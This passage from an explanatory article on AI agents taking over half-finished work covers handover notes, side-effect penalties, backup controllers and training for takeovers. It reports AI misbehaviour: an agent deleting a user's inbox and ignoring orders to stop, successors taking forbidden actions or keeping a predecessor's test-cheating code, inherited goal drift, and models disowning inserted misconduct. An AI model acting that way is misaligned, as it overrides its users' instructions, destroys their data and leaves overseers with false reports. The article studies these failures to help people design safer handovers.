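The other 739 tasks were invented conversations, customer orders and coding progress reports. Each had 8 to 17 conditions for the successor to meet, such as respecting the user's earlier choice or not repeating a completed action. GPT-5.4 had the best results.

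| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of conditions met | Tasks with every condition met |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured notes | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct state, supplied by the researchers | 98.3% | 85.3% |

With structured notes, the other five successors met every condition in 37% to 50% of tasks. A model can meet a high share of conditions on average and still miss at least one in many tasks. For example, if a model meets each of ten conditions 93% of the time, and its misses are unrelated, it meets all ten only 48% of the time.

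Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one condition in 42% of tasks. The history contained all the information it needed, but the model still had to work out which choices were current and what remained to be done. Giving it the correct state prevented most of these failures.

Structured notes help with the details their writer thought to include, so their advantage over recent transcripts depends partly on what is scored. When Li and colleagues added a check on whether the successor had recorded an order's status correctly, five of the six successors met all the conditions less often with notes than with recent transcripts. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the notes no longer had an advantage.

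A successor can also ignore a detail that the notes do include. In 19 order tasks, the notes recorded that the predecessor had already updated the customer's address. The six successors updated it again in two of 114 attempts. Repeating an address change is harmless, but the same mistake with a payment would charge the customer twice.

### When a stop condition becomes a remark

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. She says she told it "don't action until I tell you to", in a post quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its history, replacing earlier messages with a summary. In effect, it handed the task over to itself, and the summary left out her instruction.

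Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. The lost instruction probably explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on after Yue sent it several messages telling it to stop.

A condition can also remain in the record but no longer prevent action. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1,296 simulated office tasks. In each, one model correctly identified a reason not to act yet, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a handover note, and a model in a separate call read the note and chose an action. In one example, the note described the missing approval as a formality that should not delay the work. The successor acknowledged that approval was missing but still asked to send the document.

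| How the condition entered the note | Condition lost its force | Successor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression into shorter summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Deferred ownership, leaving the approval for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Deferred ownership damaged fewer notes than repeated compression but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. A likely reason is that a promise to settle the approval later can look like permission to go ahead now, while a vague summary may leave the successor more cautious.

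Sun and colleagues describe a stop condition with four fields:

- **Stop status:** whether the condition currently blocks the action.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen before the action can go ahead.
- **Owner:** who has the authority to settle the matter.
- **Fallback:** what the successor may do in the meantime.

The researchers then took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and gave each to two successors. Without repairs, the successors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers restored all four fields, the rate fell to 0%. When they restored every field except the stop status, it was 7.0%. Leaving out any one of the other fields made no difference to the action.

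In a related test, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. Telling a successor that approval is missing is therefore much less effective than telling it not to send the document. The other fields still matter because without them the successor may stop and be unable to resume the task.

Another remedy is to instruct the successor to check for authorisation before it acts. The instruction reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% but left the note unchanged. If the successor passes the same note on, the next model will face the same risk.

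These rates do not show how often agents make this mistake in real offices, because the researchers designed some of the handovers to weaken the condition and told successors to trust the note and not to stop for a mere caveat. The experiment is better evidence about what a trusting successor needs to see in a note.

### What to put in a handover note

For the security summary, a good note might look like this:

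| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal, in the user's words | Send the supplier a summary of our security controls by Friday |
| Done | Draft finished; confidential names removed |
| Evidence | Searched the draft for every name on the confidential list and found none |
| Promise | Told the supplier to expect it by 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Stop status | DO NOT SEND |
| Prerequisite | The security team's approval |
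| Owner | The head of security |
| Fallback | Ask for approval, and warn the supplier if it may be late |
| Uncertain | Whether the network diagram on page 3 is confidential |
| How to undo | The original text is in the folder "Full version" |

The fallback has the same purpose as the contingency plans in I-PASS, the hospital handover format. The evidence lets the successor repeat a check instead of relying on the predecessor's confidence. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software filled in some fields from the logs, including the changed files and the latest test command, so the predecessor could not omit them. Software could also copy each stop condition word for word into every new summary, which would have kept Yue's instruction in her agent's context.

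KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the notes as evidence and to inspect the files before relying on them. This is sensible for a claim such as "all tests pass". But a successor should presume that a stop condition still applies and obey it until it finds the approval. If the condition is out of date, obeying it causes a delay. Ignoring a condition that still applies could irreversibly disclose a confidential document to a supplier.

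The record also needs to identify which model wrote each part. In the full-transcript runs of *The Handoff Tax*, the successor received no indication that the model had changed. A reasonable compromise for strong successors would be a short note and a stored transcript they can search when something is unclear. Ganz and colleagues leave such selective handovers to future work.

### When the inherited work is wrong

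Even a complete note is little help if the predecessor did the task badly or dishonestly. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave models sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test, gone along with misconduct or written a false record. To pass, the successor had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it.

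Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. The best model passed 98% and the worst 64%. Most failures were in coding, where the five failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those, the cheat was still in the final code, and in many cases the successor had pointed out that it was wrong but kept it anyway.

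The same models almost always refused when a teammate pressed them to do something unsafe or to hide misconduct. The difference may be that a model starting from scratch has to act to cheat, while a successor can end up with a cheat in its finished work by leaving the files as it found them.

In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed successors a list of what the predecessor had changed. When the predecessor had tampered with a test, the tampering remained in one of 18 runs, compared with 17 without the list. But when the predecessor had written code that deliberately gave a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test, the code remained in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 without the list. Telling a successor about a change therefore doesn't always lead it to correct the change.

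Honest mistakes can be harder to find because nothing about them looks improper. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects real failures by agents using desktop software. In one, a user asked for his usual restaurant order. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, built on that mistake, and wrongly reported success at step 43. Half of the mistakes with visible effects took at least 17 steps to show them.

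Six agents then took over from such failures, up to 25 steps after the mistake and with no warning about it. In the best combination of agent and takeover point, the successor noticed the error 44.0% of the time. The highest share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts was 25.5%. One agent, Kimi-K3, completed 66.9% of a related set of tasks from scratch but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed work. Inheriting another agent's work is therefore not the only source of difficulty.

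A predecessor may also have drifted from its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit for a simulated investment fund while messages urged them to invest for the environment instead. The newer models kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start, but several continued the drift when they took over from an older model that had given in to the pressure. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

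In a version where the fund was supposed to switch from environmental investing to profit, most successors recognised the new goal. They put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the environmental shares they had inherited, so much of the fund was still invested according to the old goal.

Most models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to rank patients. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because the task was simpler. The models date from 2025, so the scores are less useful than the finding that a model can keep to a goal when working alone and still lose it after taking over another model's work.

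Tests of this kind often insert the predecessor's actions into the history as if the successor had taken them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can sometimes tell that the inserted actions aren't their own. When those actions were misconduct, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written them in 88% of cases. The researchers had no examples of the model's own serious misconduct for comparison, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own actions. If a model behaves well because it recognises that the earlier actions aren't its own, these tests could overstate how readily it would stop its own misconduct.

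In a real takeover, that recognition is useful, but telling the successor outright that another model did the work is simpler. The successor should then compare the work with the user's original instructions before adding to it, because the predecessor's account may contain the same mistake as the work. It can correct errors in its own draft immediately. If a correction would affect other people, as selling a fund's shares would, it should normally ask first. It should also tell the user what it found, including any false report the predecessor made. Whether it should then finish the task depends partly on developers' rules about abandoning tasks midway.

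The successor should presume that an unexplained limit or backup in a live service has a good reason, but not that a change made to fool a test does, because the purpose of that change is known. A promise that the predecessor had no authority to make is harder to handle, since someone may already be relying on it. The successor should take it to a person who can decide whether to honour it, and warn whoever received it that it may not be kept.

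### Why restarting looks cheap in these tests

In these coding and office tests, nothing gets worse while the successor reads. KC and Budathoki froze the files, and Hu and colleagues switched off automatic updates and notifications so that they could recreate each state exactly. A successor could read the whole record before acting and lose only some time and computing.

Restarting also looks less harmful than it can be in a live system, because the researchers could put the files back as they were. In *The Handoff Tax*, the stronger Claude model needed about 31 steps to do a task from the beginning and 27 to finish it from the full transcript. The stronger GPT model needed 17 steps from the beginning and 7 from the transcript. If each step takes ten seconds, the GPT model's extra ten steps take 100 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a frozen set of files, but in an online shop where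 20 requests fail every second, it means 2,000 more failures.

A successor cannot put an aircraft or a plasma back as it was. The situation also changes in ordinary office work, but more slowly. A model that inherits the security summary on Thursday can throw away the draft and write a better one. If it takes over at ten to five on Friday, it has ten minutes to get the approval or tell the supplier that the summary will be late.

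## Rules for choosing the default action

An autopilot's designers can choose its defaults for one kind of aircraft, but an AI agent that might take over a web service today and a customer's order tomorrow needs a more general rule. AI researchers have mostly tried to penalise agents for changing more than their task requires, while control engineers keep a simple backup controller ready to take over.

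### Penalising side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings although its task does not call for it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a room quickly when a vase stands on the shortest path. Its designers cannot list everything it must not break, so they subtract a general penalty from its reward:

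total reward = r − β·d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a comparison state called the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Walking through the vase saves only a moment, so the penalty outweighs the gain. A robot making an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is much larger than the penalty.

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline.

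| Baseline | Comparison state | Bad behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent took over | Preventing changes that are none of its business |
| Inaction | The world now if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now if the agent had skipped its last action | Ignoring harm that arrives later, unless it also looks ahead |

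Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three penalties made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led the agent to save the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise inaction baseline avoided both faults.

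The starting-state baseline makes little sense for a successor in a moving system, since an aircraft will be somewhere else a second later whatever the successor does. Stepwise inaction has a subtler problem, because its baseline includes whatever the predecessor set in motion. Suppose an agent takes over a car that is rolling towards a red light. If the agent skips an action, the car runs the light, so the agent is penalized for braking but not for running the light.

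### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task. Q(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for one of these goals if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

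Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)|,

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals and "no-op" means doing nothing for one step. The agent divides this by the sum of the Q(s, no-op) values, multiplies it by a chosen weight, and subtracts the result from its reward.

For example, suppose an agent repairing an online shop has three auxiliary goals: serving customers, restoring yesterday's data and installing an update. Each has a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Restarting a program would lower the first value to 9, for a penalty of 1/30, while deleting an idle backup would lower the second to 0, for a penalty of 10/30. The deletion could pass STRATUS's no-regression rule, but its penalty is ten times the restart's.

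The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. An agent that planned ahead with this penalty got the best outcome in all five. The same agent with a starting-state baseline failed in two, in one case by blocking a pallet it should have left alone. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later applied the penalty in much larger simulated worlds with a single random goal (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*). These results suggest that designers don't have to know in advance what an agent might damage, but they are weak evidence about systems that need constant control.

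### When doing nothing means a crash

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. If that crash is the baseline, an agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) apply this objection to handovers in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, noting that when an agent takes over a moving car from a human, even inaction from the start is unsafe.

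A small example shows how the penalty goes wrong. Suppose the agent has four auxiliary goals: reaching the destination, keeping the car intact, keeping the passenger safe and keeping the seats clean. Each is worth 10 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. The agent can steer around a bend carefully, or so sharply that the coffee spills.

| Future after the agent's action | Baseline future | Penalty for careful steering | Penalty for spilling |
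|---|---|---|---|
| Drives well | Skips one brief step, then drives well | 0 | 10 |
| Drives well | Never steers again | 40 | 30 |
| Never steers again | Never steers again | 0 | 0 |
| Drives well | Follows the road throughout | 0 | 10 |

Skipping one brief step works as a baseline for driving, for example, because a car can recover from a tenth of a second without steering. More generally, comparing an action with a skipped step is sound if a step is much shorter than the time budget. But this comparison can miss delayed harm, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks several steps later.

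Both teams therefore simulate further ahead, comparing a future in which the agent does nothing after its action with one in which it does nothing at all. This comparison detects the effect on the vase. In the car, however, both futures end in a wreck with coffee everywhere, so the penalty is zero even if the agent spilled the coffee first.

Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. They suggest simulating a different policy after the action, such as the one the agent is actually following. But if the agent drives well after acting and the baseline is still a wreck, careful steering is penalized more than spilling the coffee. Careful steering preserves all four goals and so differs from the wreck by 40, while spilling the coffee differs by only 30. Turner and colleagues' formula would also divide by zero, since no goal is achievable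 after the wreck.

The better reply is to change the baseline too, and compare each action with a sensible default policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road", but note that such a policy is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues say that experts can sometimes design one, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider finding a suitable default policy an open problem that researchers must solve before using these penalties for continuous control.

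Engineers have already designed default policies for some machines. For example, an autopilot that holds an aircraft's attitude is a sensible default for several minutes of flight. Nobody has written the equivalent for an unfamiliar web service, where a general-purpose agent would most need it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty for language-model agents. The designer names a baseline action for each situation, such as deferring to a person. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from the scores for the baseline action. After each step, the weight on the penalty changes by

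η·(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm just observed, from 0 to 1, α is the acceptable average, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If η is 1 and α is 0.05, a fully harmful step raises the weight by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The weight then stays level on average if one step in twenty goes wrong.

Overman and Bayati prove that average harm will not exceed the target in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target. But the proof assumes that enough caution eventually makes the agent safe. If the baseline action is to let go of the steering wheel, each accident makes the agent more cautious and so more likely to let go again.

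### Keeping a backup controller ready

Control engineers often build the safe policy first. In run-time assurance, a simple controller that they have analysed thoroughly stands by while a more capable but less trusted one does the work. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Before each command takes effect, it goes through a check:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates every state the system could reach before the next check, allowing for disturbances.
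3. If the backup could keep the system safe from all of those states, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

The broom-like system from earlier, dx/dt = 2x + u, is recoverable while the deviation x is below 0.5, provided the controller can push with a strength of 1. Suppose the backup always corrects at full strength and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. If the main controller proposes zero output, x will grow by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, before the next check, so the monitor must switch to the backup once x passes 0.41. If the main controller proposes a full push in the wrong direction, the monitor must switch at 0.32.

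The guarantee follows from repeating this check. If the system starts in a state that the backup can handle, every command the monitor allows leaves it in such a state. When a command might not, the backup takes over while it can still handle the state. This holds even if the main controller has serious bugs or is a neural network that nobody understands. But the guarantee covers only safety, so the backup might keep the broom upright forever without the main controller ever completing its task.

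The guarantee also depends on the model being correct. If the true growth rate is 3 per second instead of 2, the limit of the recoverable set is 0.33, not 0.5. The monitor would still allow zero output at a deviation of 0.4, where the full correction of 1 is too small to offset growth of 1.2.

Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst plausible growth rate. If they assume a rate of 3, the monitor would switch at about 0.25 when the default action is zero output. If the true rate is 2, the monitor will sometimes interrupt a controller that was coping well. The designers of Auto GCAS, which works in much the same way, faced the same trade-off.

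A model can also be wrong about something that doesn't appear in the equations. Cruise's car had a fallback for reaching a minimal risk condition, but its software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. The backup also needs working sensors and hardware, and the system must still be recoverable when the backup takes over. A badly overloaded grid may no longer be recoverable when a successor inherits it.

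An agent taking over can best use this design by letting the backup run the system while the agent studies it. On the TCV tokamak, a fast conventional controller can hold the plasma's vertical position while other control tasks pass to a different controller. Many fallbacks instead stop the system, for example by parking the car or ending the experiment, so using one whenever the agent is unsure could cause many unnecessary stops.

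### When a diagnosis is worth the wait

Suppose a successor can start a fallback now at a certain cost C, or spend T seconds on diagnosis first. While it waits, a harm of size L may strike. If the risk is constant, with a rate of h per second, the chance that it strikes during the diagnosis is 1 − exp(−hT). Waiting therefore costs, on average,

L·(1 − exp(−hT)),

and is the better choice if this is less than C.

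| Length of diagnosis | Average cost at h = 0.01 per second | Average cost at h = 0.0001 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.010·L | 0.0001·L |
| 10 seconds | 0.095·L | 0.001·L |
| 1 minute | 0.45·L | 0.006·L |
| 10 minutes | 0.998·L | 0.058·L |

Suppose the harm would cost $100,000 and the fallback costs $1,000. At the higher rate, a ten-second diagnosis costs about $9,500 on average, so the successor should use the fallback. At the lower rate, it costs about $100, so the successor should wait. The longest wait worth accepting is −ln(1 − C/L)/h, where C is the cost of the fallback, L is the cost of the harm, and h is the rate. This is about one second at the higher rate and 100 seconds at the lower one.

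The calculation assumes that the diagnosis always succeeds and prevents further harm, and that the fallback always works at once. If the diagnosis instead fails 20% of the time, after which the successor has to use the fallback anyway, and the fallback fails 2% of the time and causes the full harm, then using the fallback immediately costs $3,000 on average. Waiting costs about $10,100 at the higher rate and $700 at the lower one, so the immediate fallback is still better at the higher rate and waiting is still better at the lower one. If the fallback fails 10% of the time, the two options are nearly equal at the higher rate, with the immediate fallback costing $11,000 and waiting costing $11,500.

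Assuming a constant risk is another simplification. An unstable system can be harmless until its time budget runs out and then be certain to fail. In that case, waiting does no harm if the diagnosis will finish with enough time left to act on it, and causes the full harm if it won't. The loading thresholds that grid agents use are a rough way to handle a changing risk, because they allow the agent to wait only while its busiest line has spare capacity.

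A successor may also not know h. In the original example, if the two rates are equally likely, waiting ten seconds costs about $4,800 on average, so the $1,000 fallback is better, as it is whenever the chance of the higher rate is above about 10%. But if a half-second check could show which rate applies, the successor could use the fallback only at the higher rate, and the average cost would fall to about $800.

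A successor should usually find out how fast things could get worse before it tries to diagnose the problem. It may see that an aircraft is losing height, or that failed requests are doubling every minute, long before it knows why.

### What developers tell their models

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm or a recoverable set for most of the work language models do, so developers write rules in ordinary language. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that an agent with no other guidance should choose the least disruptive action that still achieves its goal. The agent should also assume that users would rather not spend money, and ask them when it is unsure what they want. It should get approval before making an irreversible decision, such as a large payment.

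"Least disruptive" has to refer to an action's outcome, not its size, since letting go of a steering wheel on a bend is a very small action that can cause a crash. Asking questions also has drawbacks. Shavit and colleagues warn that users who must approve many decisions have less time to think about each one.

OpenAI's current rules for model behavior are in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The Model Spec's October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". That is good advice for a successor, which should say as early as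 possible if it cannot control what it has received.

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude". The company uses it in training but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-purpose models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. An operator who puts a specialised model in charge of a power grid should therefore check which rules that model follows.

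Even a short instruction can change what an agent does by default. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that telling them when to quit made them substantially safer, with little effect on how well they did their tasks. The scenarios come from ToolEmu, a benchmark that uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools and is designed to expose risky actions. The results are therefore better evidence that quitting can prevent harm than that quitting is harmless.

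Telling a model to continue earlier behaviour can be dangerous. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios that began with a record of unsafe behaviour. When the instructions included one sentence asking the model to stay consistent with that record, several leading models chose another unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time. A successor should therefore continue a predecessor's plan only if it has some reason to think the plan is safe.

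Asking for help may be harder to teach. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions of an agent learned to ask which person the user meant when a contact's name was ambiguous.

### Stopping halfway

Before a task begins, an agent with doubts can follow both "when in doubt, stop" and "do not abandon a task halfway" by declining the task. The two rules conflict when the agent or its predecessor has left the system in a state that can't safely last.

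Suppose an agent takes over while an online shop is moving to a new database. Half of its customers already use the new one, and the shop takes 60 orders a minute. If the agent asks a question and waits ten minutes for the answer, each database will lack 300 orders that the other has. The agent should send every customer to one database or pause new orders before it asks.

Stopping should therefore mean going to the nearest state that can safely last until someone answers, which may involve undoing the last few steps or completing the next few. An agent can identify these states before it starts a risky operation, much as a pilot notes airports along a route. Shavit and colleagues suggest making agents "time out" periodically until a person reauthorises them, and operators could schedule these pauses for when the system is in one of the safe states.

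This also suggests what an agent should do with a step in progress when a user interrupts it, a question Feng and colleagues leave open. The agent should abort the step at once if doing so would leave nothing half changed. Otherwise, it should finish or reverse the step, whichever is safer, and tell the user how long that will take.

The exception has to be narrow, or an agent could use it to ignore any order to stop. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails could have stopped between any two deletions without making anything worse. An agent that continues after such an order should be able to name the harm that stopping immediately would cause, and should do only what is necessary to prevent it.

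## How to train and test an agent for taking over

Most agents learn a task from its usual starting point, so they practise mainly on states that their own actions lead to. After a handover, an agent starts partway through the task, in a state left by a controller that acts differently. An agent that performs very well from the usual starting point can therefore still fail when it takes over a half-finished task.

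Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, studied this problem with simulated robot arms. A language-model agent plans each task, then hands the arm to a neural network that has learned to handle objects. They call the situations in which the network is reliable its "handoff boundary":

B = {o : P(o, u) ≥ 1 − ε},

where o is what the robot observes at the handover, u is a command such as "pick up the cup", P is the probability that the network completes the command from there, and ε is the failure rate the designers accept. The boundary resembles the recoverable set, but it depends on the skill of one particular successor. A state from which some controller could recover may still be outside the boundary of the controller that receives it.

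In an existing system, the agent usually handed the whole task to the network at the start, and 71.5% of these attempts succeeded. When the network failed, the agent sometimes moved the arm and called the network again. On these second calls, the gripper was on average about 80 mm from the nearest path in the training data, and only 36.8% of the episodes succeeded. Part of the drop is probably due to harder scenes, since the agent made second calls only after a failure.

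Fang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, changing each side of the handover separately. They trained a new network to take over, using short grasping movements from many starting positions near the object. They also told the agent where to bring the gripper before handing over, and to check the result afterwards.

| Tasks completed | Original network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 72.0% | 93.0% |
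| Agent with handover instructions | 86.0% | 98.4% |

Designers who cannot retrain the successor can therefore still gain a good deal by changing how the predecessor hands over.

### Practising on states that other controllers left

The most direct way to prepare a successor is to start its training from states that other controllers reached, as the plasma teams did with states from earlier discharges. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, do this for a simulated arm that reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it:

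1. They train a network to reach for the cube.
2. They run it 500 times and save the complete state of the simulation whenever it succeeds.
3. They train the grasping network from randomly chosen saved states.
4. They save that network's successful end states and use them to train the lifting network.

The chain of three succeeded in 85.8% of 450 trials. Each network did nearly as well in the chain as it did alone, so the handovers caused few failures. A single network trained on the whole task succeeded more often, at 91.4%, but needed about 50% more training, and one of its 15 training runs produced a network that never succeeded.

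Real end states are useful partly because a successful stage can end in many ways. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) notes that a humanoid robot may finish a stage facing a different direction, with its feet in a different place, or still moving. Networks trained from a few idealised starting states became brittle, so the researchers gradually replaced those states with the real end states of earlier stages.

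A saved state must also include the controllers' internal memory. Nouri and colleagues found that the arm could jolt at the start of a run if they loaded its position without updating its motor controller's internal target. The jolt lasted one step but could destabilise training. *Sim-to-Real Learning for Humanoid Box Loco-Manipulation* (2023) saves the last command along with the robot's state, then blends the old and new controllers' commands over ten time steps. It does this in both training and use, so each network learns to cope with the blend.

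Nouri and colleagues save states only from successful runs, which suits a planned sequence of skills. In a forced handover, the predecessor may have stopped because something went wrong. An agent meant to take over in emergencies should therefore also practise on states left by controllers that failed or were interrupted. Some of these states should be beyond full recovery, so that the agent learns to limit the damage.

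Designers can train the predecessor to hand over well, too. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers a controller that can finish its phase in the way that earns it the most reward, or in a more careful way that leaves a better state for the next phase. The careful finish is better overall if

γ^T·(V_careful − V_best) > F_best − F_careful,

where F is the reward the predecessor collects, V is the reward the successor can then expect, T is the length of the predecessor's phase, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the careful finish costs the predecessor 5 points and gains the successor 20, and γ is 0.99 per step. Over a phase of 100 steps, the successor's gain is worth 7.3 points at the start, so the careful finish is better. Over 200 steps it is worth only 2.7, so even a controller trained on both phases would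 choose the careless one. Designers who want good handovers should therefore avoid discounting the next phase too heavily.

### Learning the steps between two skills

When designers cannot retrain either controller, they can add a third network that moves the robot from where one skill ends to where the next can begin, as in *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2019).

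Rewarding this network only when the next skill succeeds gives it too little information to learn from. They therefore train another network, the proximity predictor, to estimate how close each state is to a good starting state. Its target is δ^k for a state k steps away on a successful attempt, where δ is slightly below 1, and zero for states on failed attempts. At each step, the transition network earns

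P(next state) − P(current state),

where P is the predictor's estimate, plus P for the state in which it finishes. If δ were 0.9, moving from three steps away to two would raise the estimate from 0.73 to 0.81 and earn 0.08.

In one test, a simulated arm had to pick up five blocks in a row. Transitions raised its average number of successful pick-ups from 0.99 to 4.84. Without them, the arm finished the first pick-up in a pose from which it could not start the second. The arm was repeating the same skill, so even an agent that hands over to itself can leave a state it cannot use. Transitions helped less on an obstacle course where a two-legged figure had to walk, jump and crawl, raising the average number of successes from 0.72 to 1.90.

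A follow-up, *Training Transition Policies via Distribution Matching for Complex Tasks*, trains the transition to produce a mix of states and actions suited to the next skill. *SkillWeave* (2026) compares the robot's state with recorded starting states for the next skill and steers the robot towards them before transferring control. It also limits the steering time, in case the robot cannot reach a suitable state. On an unstable system, that limit would have to be shorter than the time budget.

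### Jump-start reinforcement learning

Taking over from a competent controller can also make a task easier to learn. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an existing controller, the guide, runs the first part of each attempt and a learner takes over for the rest. At first the guide does nearly everything. Whenever the pair performs well enough, the guide hands over earlier, until the learner does the whole task.

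Suppose a lock opens only after ten correct choices between left and right. A learner guessing the whole sequence needs 1,024 attempts on average. If a guide makes the first nine choices, the learner needs about two attempts to find the last one. The guide then makes only the first eight, and the learner finds the ninth in about two more attempts. Continuing this way takes about 20 attempts in all. Uchendu and colleagues prove a similar but more general result for guides that reach the states a perfect controller would visit, even if they often choose the wrong actions there.

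They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a particular object. With 20 demonstrations, the method succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 44% for the best alternative and 5% for plain imitation. With 20,000 demonstrations, it no longer beat the best alternative.

Handing over at a random moment eventually worked about as well as gradually moving the handover earlier, though it was slower at first. This suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the states the guide reaches, and less from the order in which the learner meets them. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to landing a rocket, and likewise describes the guide as replacing the task's starting states with easier ones.

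In *FARL* (2026), a system that automates much of the design of reinforcement learning, a guide helps in at most half of the training attempts. The probability of help is

0.5·max(0, 1 − u/(0.8b)),

where u is the number of training steps completed and b is the total planned. It falls steadily to zero, so the last fifth of training uses only ordinary starts. The guide hands over only after the system has checked that the state is suitable and that at least a quarter of the attempt remains.

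This schedule produces an agent that can do the task from the beginning, so designers would need to change it to prepare a successor. They could keep random handovers until training ends and use many different guides, including poor ones. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a bad guide, such as one that never moves, can slow learning. That is a drawback for an agent that will work alone, but a successor needs practice taking over from bad controllers.

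### Learning restraint from shared control

An agent trained on emergencies may become too ready to intervene. Research on shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine control the same device, offers ways to limit this. The machine doesn't know exactly what the person wants, much as an agent taking over may not know what its predecessor intended.

Many such systems wait to help until they are confident of the user's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested one on people using a joystick to make a robot arm pick up a bite of food. The system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and helped only 31% of the time.

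Their own method keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it as the user moves the joystick. It then chooses the action a with the lowest value of

Σ p(g)·C(a, g),

where p(g) is the probability of goal g, and C(a, g) is the expected remaining cost of reaching g after taking that action.

Suppose an agent takes over a drone that was heading for one of two landing pads. Flying straight to the correct pad takes 10 seconds, and going to the wrong one first takes 30 seconds in all. Flying between the pads until the goal is clear takes 12 seconds whichever pad is correct. If pad A is 60% likely to be the correct one, heading for it takes 18 seconds on average, so the agent should fly between the pads. It should commit to A only once that probability passes 90%.

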